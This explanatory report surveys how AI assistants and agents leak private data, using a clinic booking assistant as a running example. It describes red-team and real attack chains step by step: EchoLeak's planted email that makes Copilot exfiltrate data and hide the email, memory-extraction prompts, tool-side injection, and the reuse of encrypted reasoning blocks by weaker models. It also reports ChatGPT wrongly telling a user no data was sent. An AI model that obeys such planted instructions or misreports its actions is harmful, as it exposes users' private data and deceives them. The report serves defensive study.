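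RANA also depends on finding every private value. Ahrend and colleagues compared several detectors on the replies from their own test, scoring each from 0 to 1 and counting card and social security numbers nine times as much as names. GLiNER2, a small model that finds names and similar items, averaged 0.84. Claude Opus averaged 0.74, although it caught more of the leaks overall. On the text from DeepSeek-R1, simple pattern rules did best with 0.64, while GLiNER2 scored 0.62 and Opus scored 0.26. None of these detectors searched for diagnoses, which, unlike card numbers, have no fixed format.

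A clinic that uses a hosted model can't apply RANA, because the developer can't edit a trace that arrives encrypted. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) adds that the private text still has to pass to the redaction model, which gives attackers another place to look for it. The paper favors a model that doesn't write the private value at all.

### Steering the model's internal activations

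One way to attempt this without retraining is to alter a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025), in *SALT*, used part of the *Leaky Thoughts* questions to find out how these numbers differ when a leak is coming. They recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model starts to write. They averaged them separately for prompts that led to a leak in the trace and prompts that didn't, and subtracted one average from the other:

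d = mean(leak) − mean(no leak)

They then scaled d to length 1 and added a multiple of it to the activations for new prompts:

h′ = h + λd

Here h is the original list of numbers and λ sets the strength of the change. Since d points towards leaking, λ must be negative to push the model away from it. Batra and colleagues chose λ on a separate set of questions and applied the change once, at the model's last layer.

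| Model | Traces that leaked, before | Traces that leaked, after | Utility, before | Utility, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

*SALT* presents these changes as reductions of 18% to 31%, which is correct in relative terms, but QwQ-32B still leaked in well over half of its traces. The largest relative reduction was in a model that could hardly do the task. *SALT* also claims that utility fell by less than 5%, but Llama's fell by 6.3%.

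The leak and no-leak prompts may also differ in ways unrelated to privacy, such as the type of question, and d will reflect those differences too. *The Model's Tell* (2026) reduces a similar problem for attacks that extract protected text from the context. It uses only attack prompts, comparing those where the model reproduced at least half of the protected text with those where it reproduced less. Because all the prompts are attacks, the resulting direction can't just separate hostile requests from innocent ones, although the paper acknowledges that it may still mix several factors.

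Steering needs access to a model's internals, so only the provider or a developer with the weights can use it.

### Training the model to keep its reasoning clean

Das and colleagues wrote 350 example questions on medical and financial topics, each with a reasoning trace that refers to private details only in general terms. They trained five open models on these examples and compared this training with a long system prompt that defines personal information and forbids the model to repeat or even think about it. They report that both methods substantially reduced leaks with little loss of usefulness. The prompt worked best on the strongest models, while weaker ones needed training.

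The prompt's success is surprising given the *Leaky Thoughts* result. A detailed list of what counts as private may work better than a request for placeholders. Das and colleagues' opening example slightly overstates the problem. While drafting an anonymous announcement, gpt-oss-20b repeats an employee's name, staff number and email address in its reasoning trace, but the user had only asked it to keep these out of the final output.

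Puerto and colleagues tried to reduce leaks indirectly, by training models to follow instructions of any kind while reasoning. This should help with privacy if traces leak because models ignore instructions at that stage. The training examples contain no private data. They are school-level maths problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as to write it as a bulleted plan or in the voice of Albert Einstein.

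This training made the answers worse at following instructions, so the researchers trained two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. One is active while the model writes the trace, and the other while it writes the answer. Swapping them takes about 13 milliseconds.

The table gives the scores before and after. Privacy scores again run from 0 to 100, "chats" are the real chatbot conversations, and the last column shows the percentage of maths problems solved.

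| Model | Trace, passwords | Answer, passwords | Trace, chats | Answer, chats | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26 → 22 | 74 → 23 | 19 → 42 | 51 → 44 | 28 → 15 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 14 → 45 | 95 → 72 | 14 → 61 | 78 → 74 | 41 → 22 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 13 → 79 | 97 → 97 | 20 → 54 | 85 → 77 | 41 → 23 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 12 → 90 | 100 → 99 | 18 → 86 | 95 → 90 | 45 → 28 |
| Phi 4 3.8B | 12 → 54 | 58 → 46 | 17 → 73 | 64 → 75 | 35 → 20 |
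| Phi 4 14B | 75 → 92 | 74 → 87 | 0 → 72 | 97 → 82 | 41 → 26 |

The traces improved far more than they did with steering. The training data never mentioned privacy, so this is good evidence that poor instruction-following causes much of the leakage. But the answers became less private in five of the six models on the chats, and in four of the six on the passwords. The combined score that Puerto and colleagues emphasise hides this because the traces improved so much. For the clinic, a leak in the answer is worse because the brother is certain to see the answer.

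Every model also lost more than a third of its maths score. Puerto and colleagues attribute this partly to their small training set and partly to a more general conflict between reasoning well and following instructions, and they think a provider could reduce the loss with a larger training run. But on the password task, Qwen 3 14B served 83% of authorised users, up from 73%. The researchers avoided reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, partly because using it on the trace can make the trace harder to monitor.

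Finally, they tested the trained models against the injection from *Leaky Thoughts* that asks for the reasoning. Under this attack, the trained Qwen 3 14B's answers scored 42 for privacy on the chats, up from 32 without training. The average gain across the six models was only 3.5 points, and Phi 4 14B scored 14 points lower after training. The trained models normally write far fewer private details in their traces, so much of what leaked probably came from the user's original message, which was still in the context.

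The clinic's assistant has the same weakness as long as its memory contains the word "epilepsy". It only needs the length of Ana's appointments, forty minutes, to book the right slot. If the note records only that length, the assistant has no diagnosis to write in a trace, a summary or an answer.

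## How do memory, tools and other agents carry private data out, and what stops them?

A note that records only the length of Ana's appointments keeps the word "epilepsy" out of the model's reasoning. But the assistant also reads other patients' records, letters from outside the clinic and whatever its tools return, and it can pass any of this to the wrong person. Most of this information can be shared with some people but not others. For example, the receptionist and the neurologist need to know that Ana is coming on Thursday, but her employer doesn't.

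*Contextual integrity*, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, fits this better than dividing information into secret and public. It holds that information may move only under the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. A flow has five parts: the person the information describes, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves. Ana told her neurologist about her epilepsy in medical confidence. That confidence allows the neurologist to tell the booking desk that Ana needs a forty-minute appointment. If the assistant tells her brother the same thing, it breaks the norm, which doesn't cover him as a recipient.

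The theory doesn't settle every case. If Ana's brother usually drives her to the clinic, he may reasonably expect to hear when her appointment is, but not what it is for. Someone at the clinic has to decide what he can be told before any software can enforce that decision.

### One caller's request, another patient's record

An agent's memory usually holds too much to load at once, so software picks out the records that most resemble the current request. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) writes this step as:

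E(q, M) = the k records in M with the highest f(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the new request, M is the memory, qᵢ is a request stored in it, and f measures how similar q and qᵢ are. The software places these k records in the context as examples for the model. If all users share one memory, the context for one person's request can contain other people's requests.

The study tested attacks on two agents of this kind. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about health records by writing and running code, and RAP shops on a simulated website. Each ran on GPT-4o with 200 past requests in memory, and the attacker could only send requests. Each attack request asked the agent to output the earlier requests before doing anything else, and specified a form of output the agent could produce. The form matters because a shopping agent can type into a search box but may have no way to print a list. GPT-4 wrote thirty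 variations of the attack request, intended to retrieve different records.

The thirty requests recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. When the researchers left out the part of their requests about output format, the totals fell to 36 and 6.

The agents revealed nearly every record that the attack requests brought into their context. EHRAgent revealed 50 of 55 different records, and RAP revealed 26 of 27. The other records stayed private mainly because the attack kept retrieving the same ones. An attacker who has worked out how the software measures similarity can partly avoid this repetition. Fifty requests written for RAP's measure raised the number of different records retrieved from 35 to 84, although RAP revealed a smaller share of them.

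The attack's success also depended heavily on how the agent measured similarity between requests. EHRAgent uses edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. When the researchers compared embeddings instead, the attack recovered 20 requests rather than 50. They also conclude that larger memories are riskier. The attack did recover more requests in total from a larger memory, with 59 from a memory of 500 and 31 from a memory of 50. But the share of the memory it recovered fell from 62% to 12%, so any one patient would be less exposed to a fixed number of attacks.

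Neither agent kept its users' data separate, though doing so would limit the attack, according to the study. The clinic's software should first establish who is calling, then search only the records that person is allowed to see, so that no wording of a request can retrieve any others.

Separating users doesn't protect a patient from the tools that the agent uses on her behalf. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes SPORE, an attack that comes from the tool's side. The agent's context holds the user's long-term memory next to the descriptions of its tools, and the model fills in the details of each tool call, so private records can leave in a call that looks routine. SPORE also uses the agent's memory to keep influencing it in later sessions. It recovered up to 80.0% of the records with no limit on how often users triggered it, and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. At the clinic, the tool might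 be an outside service that sends text reminders. It needs only a phone number and a time, but the model could give it the whole note.

### From a planted email to an outgoing request

Prompt injection lets an outsider affect a session they have no access to. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The security company Aim Labs found it, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, announced it. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, set out the steps:

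1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like a normal request to a colleague, so Microsoft's classifier for planted instructions lets it through.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search brings the email into the context together with internal files.
3. The model follows the planted text. It picks out sensitive information and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer. The email also tells the model not to mention the email.
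4. A filter should remove links to outside sites, but it only recognises the usual way of writing them. The planted text asks for a variant that gives the address separately, like a footnote.
5. The employee's software tries to load the image automatically. A browser rule blocks images from unapproved sites, so the attacker has the request go through a Microsoft Teams preview service that is on the approved list.
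6. The Teams service fetches the address, and the attacker reads the stolen data in their own server's log.

The employee doesn't click on anything and sees at most a broken image. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May, and the public learned of it in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, which is fair if "real-world" means that it worked on a widely used product. Researchers carried it out, and there are no known victims. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a close predecessor, a Copilot flaw reported in February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack needed the user to click the link.

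Ravia calls the general problem "LLM Scope Violation". Willison counts EchoLeak as an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines private data, text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. The clinic's assistant has all three once it can read referral letters and send email.

### Closing one exit at a time

Microsoft's fix closed this route, but researchers soon found others. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that starts with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contains text for Copilot's search box, and Copilot treats it as instructions. When the victim clicks, Copilot searches the mailbox and writes the subject line of an email, which may include a login code, into an image address.

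Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after the model had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as the model wrote it and requested the image immediately. The approved list again let the data out, this time through Bing's image search, which fetches any address it receives. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it and registered it as CVE-2026-42824. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of attackers using the flaw.

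A third Copilot attack, demonstrated in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, used a web font to leak an email. When a user opened a shared Word document and typed a greeting, hidden text in the document made Copilot find a particular email and display a small web page that loaded its font from the attacker's server. The request for the font contained the text of the email. Microsoft blocked this method in March 2026.

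The same researcher combined the exit with Copilot's memory. A planted instruction in a document got Copilot to store a rule for later conversations, and from then on Copilot sent out any password the user pasted into a chat. Deleting the document wouldn't have stopped this, because the rule was now in Copilot's memory. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by December 2025, but its documentation still stated in April 2026 that memory changes leave no entries in the audit log, so a company that suspected such an attack would have had no central record to check. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reported another attack chain, CoSnitch, which also used malicious links and planted memories and which Microsoft has since patched.

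After researchers showed that a planted email could make ChatGPT add private data to a web address, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from changing addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes how the ZombieAgent attack bypassed this restriction. The attacker supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in sequence. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025.

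Data can also leave without an obvious web request. Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt* reports that the closed environment where ChatGPT runs code could send data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Researchers at the security company Check Point tested this on a file of laboratory results that included a patient's name. ChatGPT then told the user it hadn't sent the information to anyone. The attack required the user to paste in a malicious prompt, perhaps from a web page of productivity tips. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026.

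*Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the case closest to the clinic's. An attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions for Gemini in its description. When the user asked about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the private ones into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in many company set-ups. A filter on web addresses would not have stopped this, because the data left through the calendar. A clinic that shares its calendar with outside doctors would be open to the same leak.

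Planted text can also come from a tool's own provider. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud admitted that its official command-line tool had returned instructions to AI agents in place of normal results. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents were told to supply the user's login name and network address, the agent's task, and the instructions it was working under. Alibaba Cloud described this as a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop returning such prompts. The developer who reported it supplied none of the data, and there is no sign that any agent did. But the response came from the company's own systems with a valid security certificate, so checking that the tool was genuine wouldn't have exposed the problem.

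A post on Embrace The Red argues that the agent's ability to send data out is the only part of the trifecta that companies can realistically limit. Copilot reads private data and outside text by default, and no fix reliably stops a model from following planted instructions. Google and OpenAI now restrict which web addresses their assistants may open on their own, using their search indexes to recognise public pages. The post recommends copying this restriction, but describes it as a limit on large-scale theft and not a complete fix.

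### Harmless pieces that add up

Unlike the attacks described so far, the leaks studied in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) happen without an attacker, when everyone behaves normally. In the opening example, an employee asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant bill, the calendar shows a lunch, the contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a question about non-compete clauses. The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for a new job and writes this in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

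The researchers count a case as this kind of leak if the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result is enough to support it, and some combination of two or more results is. At the clinic, the calendar might show a double slot, the room list a test of brain activity, and the transport service a note that Ana isn't allowed to drive. None of these results includes a diagnosis, but together they point to epilepsy.

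Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, has 1,000 invented cases. Each offers six tools, two to five of which the task requires. The model chooses tools from their descriptions, then receives stored results from the ones it chose and writes an answer. Another model judges whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion, and a second model reviews those judgments. People who checked a sample of the cases agreed with the judgments on answers 90.3% of the time.

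Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% for tasks that needed two tools to 93.4% for tasks that needed five. It stayed above 80% when the researchers removed unnecessary tools, and when they looked only at cases whose wording gave the fewest hints.

These rates don't measure the risk in everyday use. The researchers started each case from a sensitive conclusion and designed it so that every tool result the task needed also contained a piece of that conclusion. Most real requests won't combine the two this way, but the benchmark does show that models rarely detect the risk when they do.

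Qiao and colleagues also ran four of the models with reasoning switched on and judged the reasoning separately from the answer. Across 4,000 pairs, the results were:

| Where the conclusion appeared | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 2,855 | 71.4% |
| Reasoning only | 440 | 11.0% |
| Answer only | 402 | 10.1% |
| Neither | 303 | 7.6% |

The 440 cases in the second row would pass any check that looks only at answers, although anyone who could read the reasoning would learn the conclusion. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have missed the leaks in the 402 cases in the third row. The test used whatever reasoning the provider returned, which may be incomplete for some models. Gemini's reasoning leaked in 67.7% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro's in 90.4%, and part of that gap could come from what each provider chooses to show.

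Turning reasoning on lowered the share of answers that leaked private data from 89.4% to 81.4%. The researchers then tested three versions of a privacy instruction in the prompt. With reasoning off, the best version lowered this share only to 86.7%. With reasoning on, an instruction to include only what the task required lowered it to 69.8%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 97.9% to 94.2%.

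Training did somewhat better. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. On 500 new cases, with reasoning off, the share of cases with a leak fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, and the model still completed 97.4% of the tasks. The new cases were built the same way as the training data, so the gain might be smaller on cases written by others.

### Messages between agents

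Larger systems divide the work among several agents. The clinic might have one agent to talk to callers, one to read patient records and one to manage the calendar. The records agent could answer a question about appointment length with "forty minutes, because of her epilepsy", and the diagnosis would then enter the context of the agent talking to Ana's brother. A filter on the final answer can't detect this leak until that agent repeats the diagnosis.

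Qiao and colleagues point to AgentLeak, a 2026 benchmark by Yagoubi and colleagues that covers this gap. It examines several channels in multi-agent systems, including the messages agents send each other and their tool calls. A test that scores only the final answer would count the records agent's remark as a leak only if the brother saw it. Under contextual integrity, the remark is already a leak, because the agent that talks to callers did not need the diagnosis.

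Dividing data among agents offers little protection if one of them can question the others. Qiao and colleagues also describe work by Patil and colleagues (2025), in which a hostile agent puts a series of questions to agents that each hold part of a data set, then combines their replies to reconstruct private facts about a person. Each reply might pass a check on its own. To catch the leak, software would have to track what the questioner has already learned, which is harder than checking one message.

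SPILLage, another 2026 study that Qiao and colleagues mention, found that web agents overshare through clicks and navigation as well as text. If the clinic's assistant opened a page about epilepsy medication while booking Ana's taxi, the website's owner could learn something from the visit alone.

### Ordinary faults

Private data can leak through ordinary security mistakes, even when the attacker knows nothing about language models and the model makes no error in judgment. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek log database exposed on the internet. Such mistakes are more serious with agents because each request repeats the whole context, so a single log may hold many copies of Ana's diagnosis.

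Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports how a team from the security company Dragos tried to measure what happens to this data. Between July and November 2026, the team sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained fake passwords, access keys and web addresses that nobody had a legitimate reason to use, so any attempt to use one meant that a person or program had seen the prompt.

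The team concluded that intruders had obtained data from at least three providers. In the worst case, they took a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud service, tried some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. The team also found that companies reselling access to models through a marketplace could use the marketplace's standard logging features to read and keep customers' prompts. Some providers didn't appear to honour customers' privacy settings, including those that promised to retain no data. One planted link eventually turned up in a company chat in China.

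These results show that such failures happen, but not how common they are. The report doesn't give the number of providers the team tested, and a few careless resellers could account for much of what the team found. The failures still matter to the clinic, which can't inspect its provider's logs and has to rely on a contract. Nothing in a system prompt affects what the provider stores, so the only protection entirely under the clinic's control is to send the provider less data.

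### Giving the model less to leak

The simplest way to send less is to load only the data a task requires. Qiao and colleagues cite AirGapAgent, a 2024 design by Bagdasarian and colleagues that restricts an agent to the data relevant to its task. At the clinic, ordinary software could read Ana's record and pass on only the forty minutes.

This selection has to happen before the model reads anything an outsider wrote, because a planted instruction could make more data seem relevant. Selection works best for narrow tasks. If the neurologist asks for a summary of tomorrow's patients, the diagnoses are relevant and the model has to read them.

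An agent sometimes has to use data that its model doesn't need to see. To send Ana a confirmation, the model must choose the right recipient, but it doesn't need her phone number. The software can give it a reference such as "contact 2" and insert the number when the model calls the messaging tool. The model's reasoning can then refer to contact 2 without putting the number in a trace, a summary or a provider's log. Models mostly failed to use the placeholders in *Leaky Thoughts*, but a reference doesn't rely on the model to hide the number, because the model never receives it.

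References alone don't protect Ana's phone number if a planted instruction makes the model email "contact 2" to the attacker. Software that replaces every reference it finds will insert her real number and send it, so the software must also restrict where each value may go. This is easy for the staff password, which should only go to the calendar system. It is harder for a phone number, which has more legitimate destinations, and harder still for an appointment time, which has even more.

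### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, an agent design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies such rules to every value the agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL works and presents a design that builds on it.

CaMeL divides the job between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts values from untrusted material, such as emails. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan, calls the tools and stores the extracted values as variables. Each variable has tags, called capabilities, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its contents and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

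Suppose the clinic's receptionist asks the assistant to book the patient named in a new referral letter and email a confirmation to the referring doctor. Someone has hidden an instruction in the letter for the assistant to email out the week's bookings.

1. The privileged model sees only the receptionist's request. Its plan is to read the letter, extract the patient's name and the doctor's address, look up the slot length, find a free slot, book it and email the confirmation.
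2. The interpreter fetches the letter and gives it to the quarantined model, which also reads the hidden instruction. This model can only fill in the name and the address. The privileged model never sees its output, so the letter can't add a step to the plan.
3. The interpreter looks up Ana's slot length, finds Thursday at ten and books it.
4. Before it sends the email, the interpreter checks the tags on everything in the message.

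The tags might look like this:

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's name | Referral letter | Ana, clinic staff, her registered doctor |
| Slot length | Patient record | Clinic staff |
| Appointment time | Calendar | Ana, clinic staff, her registered doctor |
| Recipient's address | Referral letter | Clinic staff |

Separating the models stops the attack described in the hidden instruction, but a cleverer attacker would leave the plan alone and change the data. If the letter gave the attacker's own address as the doctor's, the plan would still be correct, but the email would go to the attacker. The tags are meant to prevent this. The address came from the letter and doesn't match that of Ana's registered doctor, the only outsider allowed to read the appointment time, so the policy denies the call.

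The policy would also deny it if the letter were genuine and Ana had changed doctors. A staff member would then have to confirm the new address. If this happened several times a day, staff might start to approve such requests without reading them, which would remove much of the protection.

The brother's phone call is different because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, and here the user is the person who shouldn't get the information. The privileged model would write a plan to look up Ana's appointment and tell him about it. Separating the models doesn't prevent this, so the protection depends on the tags and on the software identifying the caller. If the clinic treats the reply itself as a tool call, the policy can check the caller against the list of permitted readers. Message channels can't make this distinction, because Ana and her brother would read the same channel but have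 different rights.

Strict tags can also block useful work. The free slot on Thursday depends on the slot length, which only staff may read. In most systems that track information this way, a computed value inherits the restrictions of everything that went into it, so the assistant couldn't tell anyone outside the clinic about the slot, including Ana. The clinic would have to write an exception, perhaps that Ana and anyone she has authorised may hear the start time but not the length. People have to decide which exceptions are appropriate, because CaMeL only enforces the rules they set.

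### What tracking can miss

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticizes CaMeL's restricted Python for keeping features, including Python's error handling, that make it hard to prove in advance where information can go. If a plan stops with an error only for patients who need a double slot, the caller can infer from the error that Ana needs one, even though he never receives a tagged value. The paper recommends a purpose-built language in which a program that could break a rule wouldn't run.

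According to the same paper, CaMeL has clear advantages over a sandbox, which limits the systems an agent can reach. If a sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks what each message contains and where the contents came from. It also needs no access to a model's internals, so the clinic could use it with a hosted model.

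CaMeL evaluates its policies while the agent is working, so it may detect a forbidden step after the agent has already changed the calendar. *CaMeLoT* moves some of this checking earlier by verifying plans before they run. It uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. The clinic could require, for example, that the assistant never sends an email after opening a patient's record unless a member of staff has approved it. Temporal logic can also require that something eventually happens, such as a message to the patient after every cancelled appointment.

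Neither design fully protects against harmless facts that reveal something private when combined. If the transport service, the room list and the calendar each hold something that Ana's brother is allowed to know, the combination will carry tags that let him read it, even though it reveals her diagnosis. To prevent this, someone at the clinic has to foresee the combination and write a rule against it. A small clinic would probably find it easier to keep the transport notes and the room list away from the assistant when a caller only wants to change an appointment time.

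The clinic can also track data only within its own software. The quarantined model still processes the letter on the provider's machines, and the provider may log it. The provider may also return the model's reasoning about the letter as an encrypted block, which the clinic can store but can't read, and whose individual parts it can't tag.

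## How have outsiders read reasoning that was hidden or encrypted?

The clinic's software stores encrypted reasoning blocks that the clinic can't read. For part of 2026, a stranger who obtained one could have recovered its contents without breaking the encryption, by sending the block back to the provider and getting a model to output the text.

Providers send these blocks to the developer's software because a model needs its earlier reasoning to continue after a tool call. Keeping the reasoning on the provider's own servers would mean storing a great deal of text, and some customers have asked the provider to retain nothing. Sending it encrypted avoids both problems and lets a developer switch to another of the provider's models during a conversation without losing the reasoning.

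### What the encryption promises

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, report that as of July no provider had described its encryption in detail. The cryptographer Matthew Green had already worked out much of it by experiment. He noticed that a block gets longer when the model reasons for longer, and that changing the encrypted part produces an error. Both observations point to authenticated encryption, a standard technique that hides a text and also reveals any change to it:

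(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

Here P is the reasoning trace, K is the provider's secret key, and N is a number the provider uses only once. A is associated data that stays readable, such as a header with the model's name. The result is the ciphertext C, the unreadable form of the trace, and a tag T, a short code calculated from everything else. When a block comes back, the server recalculates the tag and rejects the block if the tags don't match.

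Someone without K therefore can't read the trace or change it unnoticed. But the tag proves only that a system with K made the block. Unless the associated data or the trace identifies Ana's conversation and the server checks it, a block from her booking is also valid in a stranger's request.

The encryption also stops protecting the trace once the block returns to the provider, because the server has to decrypt the block and put the trace into the model's context. After that, the trace stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it.

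### Green's replay tests

In May 2026, Matthew Green tested what happens when unaltered encrypted reasoning blocks are sent outside their original context. He reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted old blocks out of order, in other sessions and even from other accounts. OpenAI also accepted blocks from one model in requests to another, while Anthropic's models did so less readily.

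He concluded that each provider probably encrypted all its customers' reasoning with a single key that rarely changed. Customers who had opted for zero retention might not expect their reasoning to be encrypted with the same key as everyone else's.

An accepted block shows that the server could decrypt it, but the model might still ignore its contents. In most of Green's tests, replaying a block had no visible effect. The clearest exception was a block from a session that had reasoned about a social security number. When he replayed it in a new session on a different account, GPT-5.5 produced the same number without any prompting.

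Green couldn't turn this into an attack. When he told a model to think about a secret but not reveal it, models that later received the block mostly didn't reveal it either. He saw a risk for developers whose chat applications let users insert structured data into a request, because a hostile user could add a reasoning block from elsewhere and make the model behave unpredictably.

Green reported the replays to both companies, along with his tests of what the length of reasoning can reveal. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his results, and he sent his scripts too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might warn developers in its documentation. Green called Anthropic's decision fine, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts. He couldn't say what harm this reuse would cause, but thought it better to prevent it before someone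 found out.

### Using a weaker model to read a stronger one's reasoning

Someone did within weeks. On 11 August, Green added a note to *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* that other researchers had built a real attack on his findings. These were Panfilov and colleagues, who had run their tests in early July. They distinguish three ways in which a block can work outside the place it came from:

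| Compatibility | What the provider accepts | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Across sessions | A block from another conversation, or in a different order | Can build a false history around real reasoning |
| Across users | A block from someone else's account | Can have strangers' reasoning decrypted |
| Across models | A block from another of the provider's models | Can choose the model that is easiest to persuade |

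The attack was practical because one model could use reasoning blocks produced by another model from the same company. Providers train their strongest models to refuse requests for their reasoning and add filters to detect such requests, but their cheaper models have weaker defences. Panfilov and colleagues took a block from a strong model such as Claude Opus 4.8, put it in a request to a weaker model from the same company, and got the weaker model to copy out the reasoning as if it were its own. The strong model never received a suspicious request, so a provider that monitored only that model's traffic would have noticed nothing.

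The attack worked on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each company, the researchers looked for the weakest model that could read the other models' blocks, and chose Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini Robotics 1.6. A single fixed request worked on Haiku throughout the main test. Luna required several versions of the request, repeated attempts and ways around OpenAI's safeguards.

In the compatibility test, only Claude Fable 5 could read blocks from Fable 5, but the other Claude models could all read one another's. At OpenAI, the three GPT-5.6 models could read one another's blocks and those of the older models, while the older models could read only their own. The Gemini models could all read one another's blocks.

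### Checking a copy without the original

Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces to compare with their copies, so they compared lengths. Providers report how many reasoning tokens a model has used, because developers pay for them. The researchers gave each model 120 programming problems and recorded this number. They then extracted the traces and sent them back to the same model as ordinary input to get the provider's token count. If a copy is complete, the ratio of the two counts should be close to 1.

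Panfilov and colleagues report the results in a summary published with the security company Snyk. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of the copies were within 5% of the original length. The copies contained about five times as much text as the reasoning summaries that developers normally receive.

Matching lengths are good evidence that the weaker model wasn't just summarising, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't verify every token. A model could replace a password with another of the same length, or rephrase a paragraph, without changing the total much. The check also assumes that the provider's count is accurate.

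Their search for secrets in public logs offers a second, indirect check. They found 704 sensitive items in the reasoning from real users' sessions, and 640 of them also appeared in the visible conversation. According to the paper, the weaker model received the encrypted block but not the original conversation. It could hardly have guessed hundreds of names and keys correctly, so it must have copied them from the trace.

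### Secrets in published logs

People often publish whole agent sessions so that others can reproduce their work, usually with the encrypted blocks still in the files. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. They then used a language model to search the text for private information.

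It flagged only 0.3% of the blocks. But a long session can contain many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions (328) leaked at least one sensitive item that the researchers count as real. Some sessions were benchmark runs in which the model handles an invented person's details, so the researchers also counted genuine users' sessions separately. The genuine users' sessions contained 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 62 API keys, which let software use a paid service on someone's account. They also contained 130 names, 36 postal addresses and 30 personal email addresses.

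The figures are weak evidence about agent sessions in general, because people choose which sessions to publish and many probably leave out the ones with obvious secrets. The researchers expect private logs to contain more. They deleted what they found after counting it, and didn't report how many of the keys still worked. The language model used for flagging will also have made mistakes.

The 64 items missing from the visible conversation are the most worrying, because the person who published the session had no way to find them. Some may have entered the trace from the agent's memory. Others may be secrets that the user deleted from the visible text without realising that the block still contained them. A few could be copying errors by the weaker model, since a password with one wrong character would not appear in the conversation.

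Removing private details from a session can itself put them into the reasoning trace. Suppose the clinic's developer tests the assistant on Ana's real record and wants to post the session online to ask for help with a fault. The developer first asks the agent to remove all personal details. The model goes back through the conversation and, in its reasoning, lists Ana's full name, date of birth and epilepsy as details to remove. They no longer appear in the visible text, but the newest reasoning block now lists them all in one place.

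Panfilov and colleagues repeatedly saw models state private details while deciding what to do about them, a behavior that *Leaky Thoughts* measured. In one example, GPT-5.2 Codex wrote out in its reasoning the API keys it had to remove before a user published some code. Redaction tools can't remove such details because, like the user, they can't read the encrypted reasoning blocks. The only safe option is to delete the blocks before sharing the session.

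### Harmful text and planted instructions

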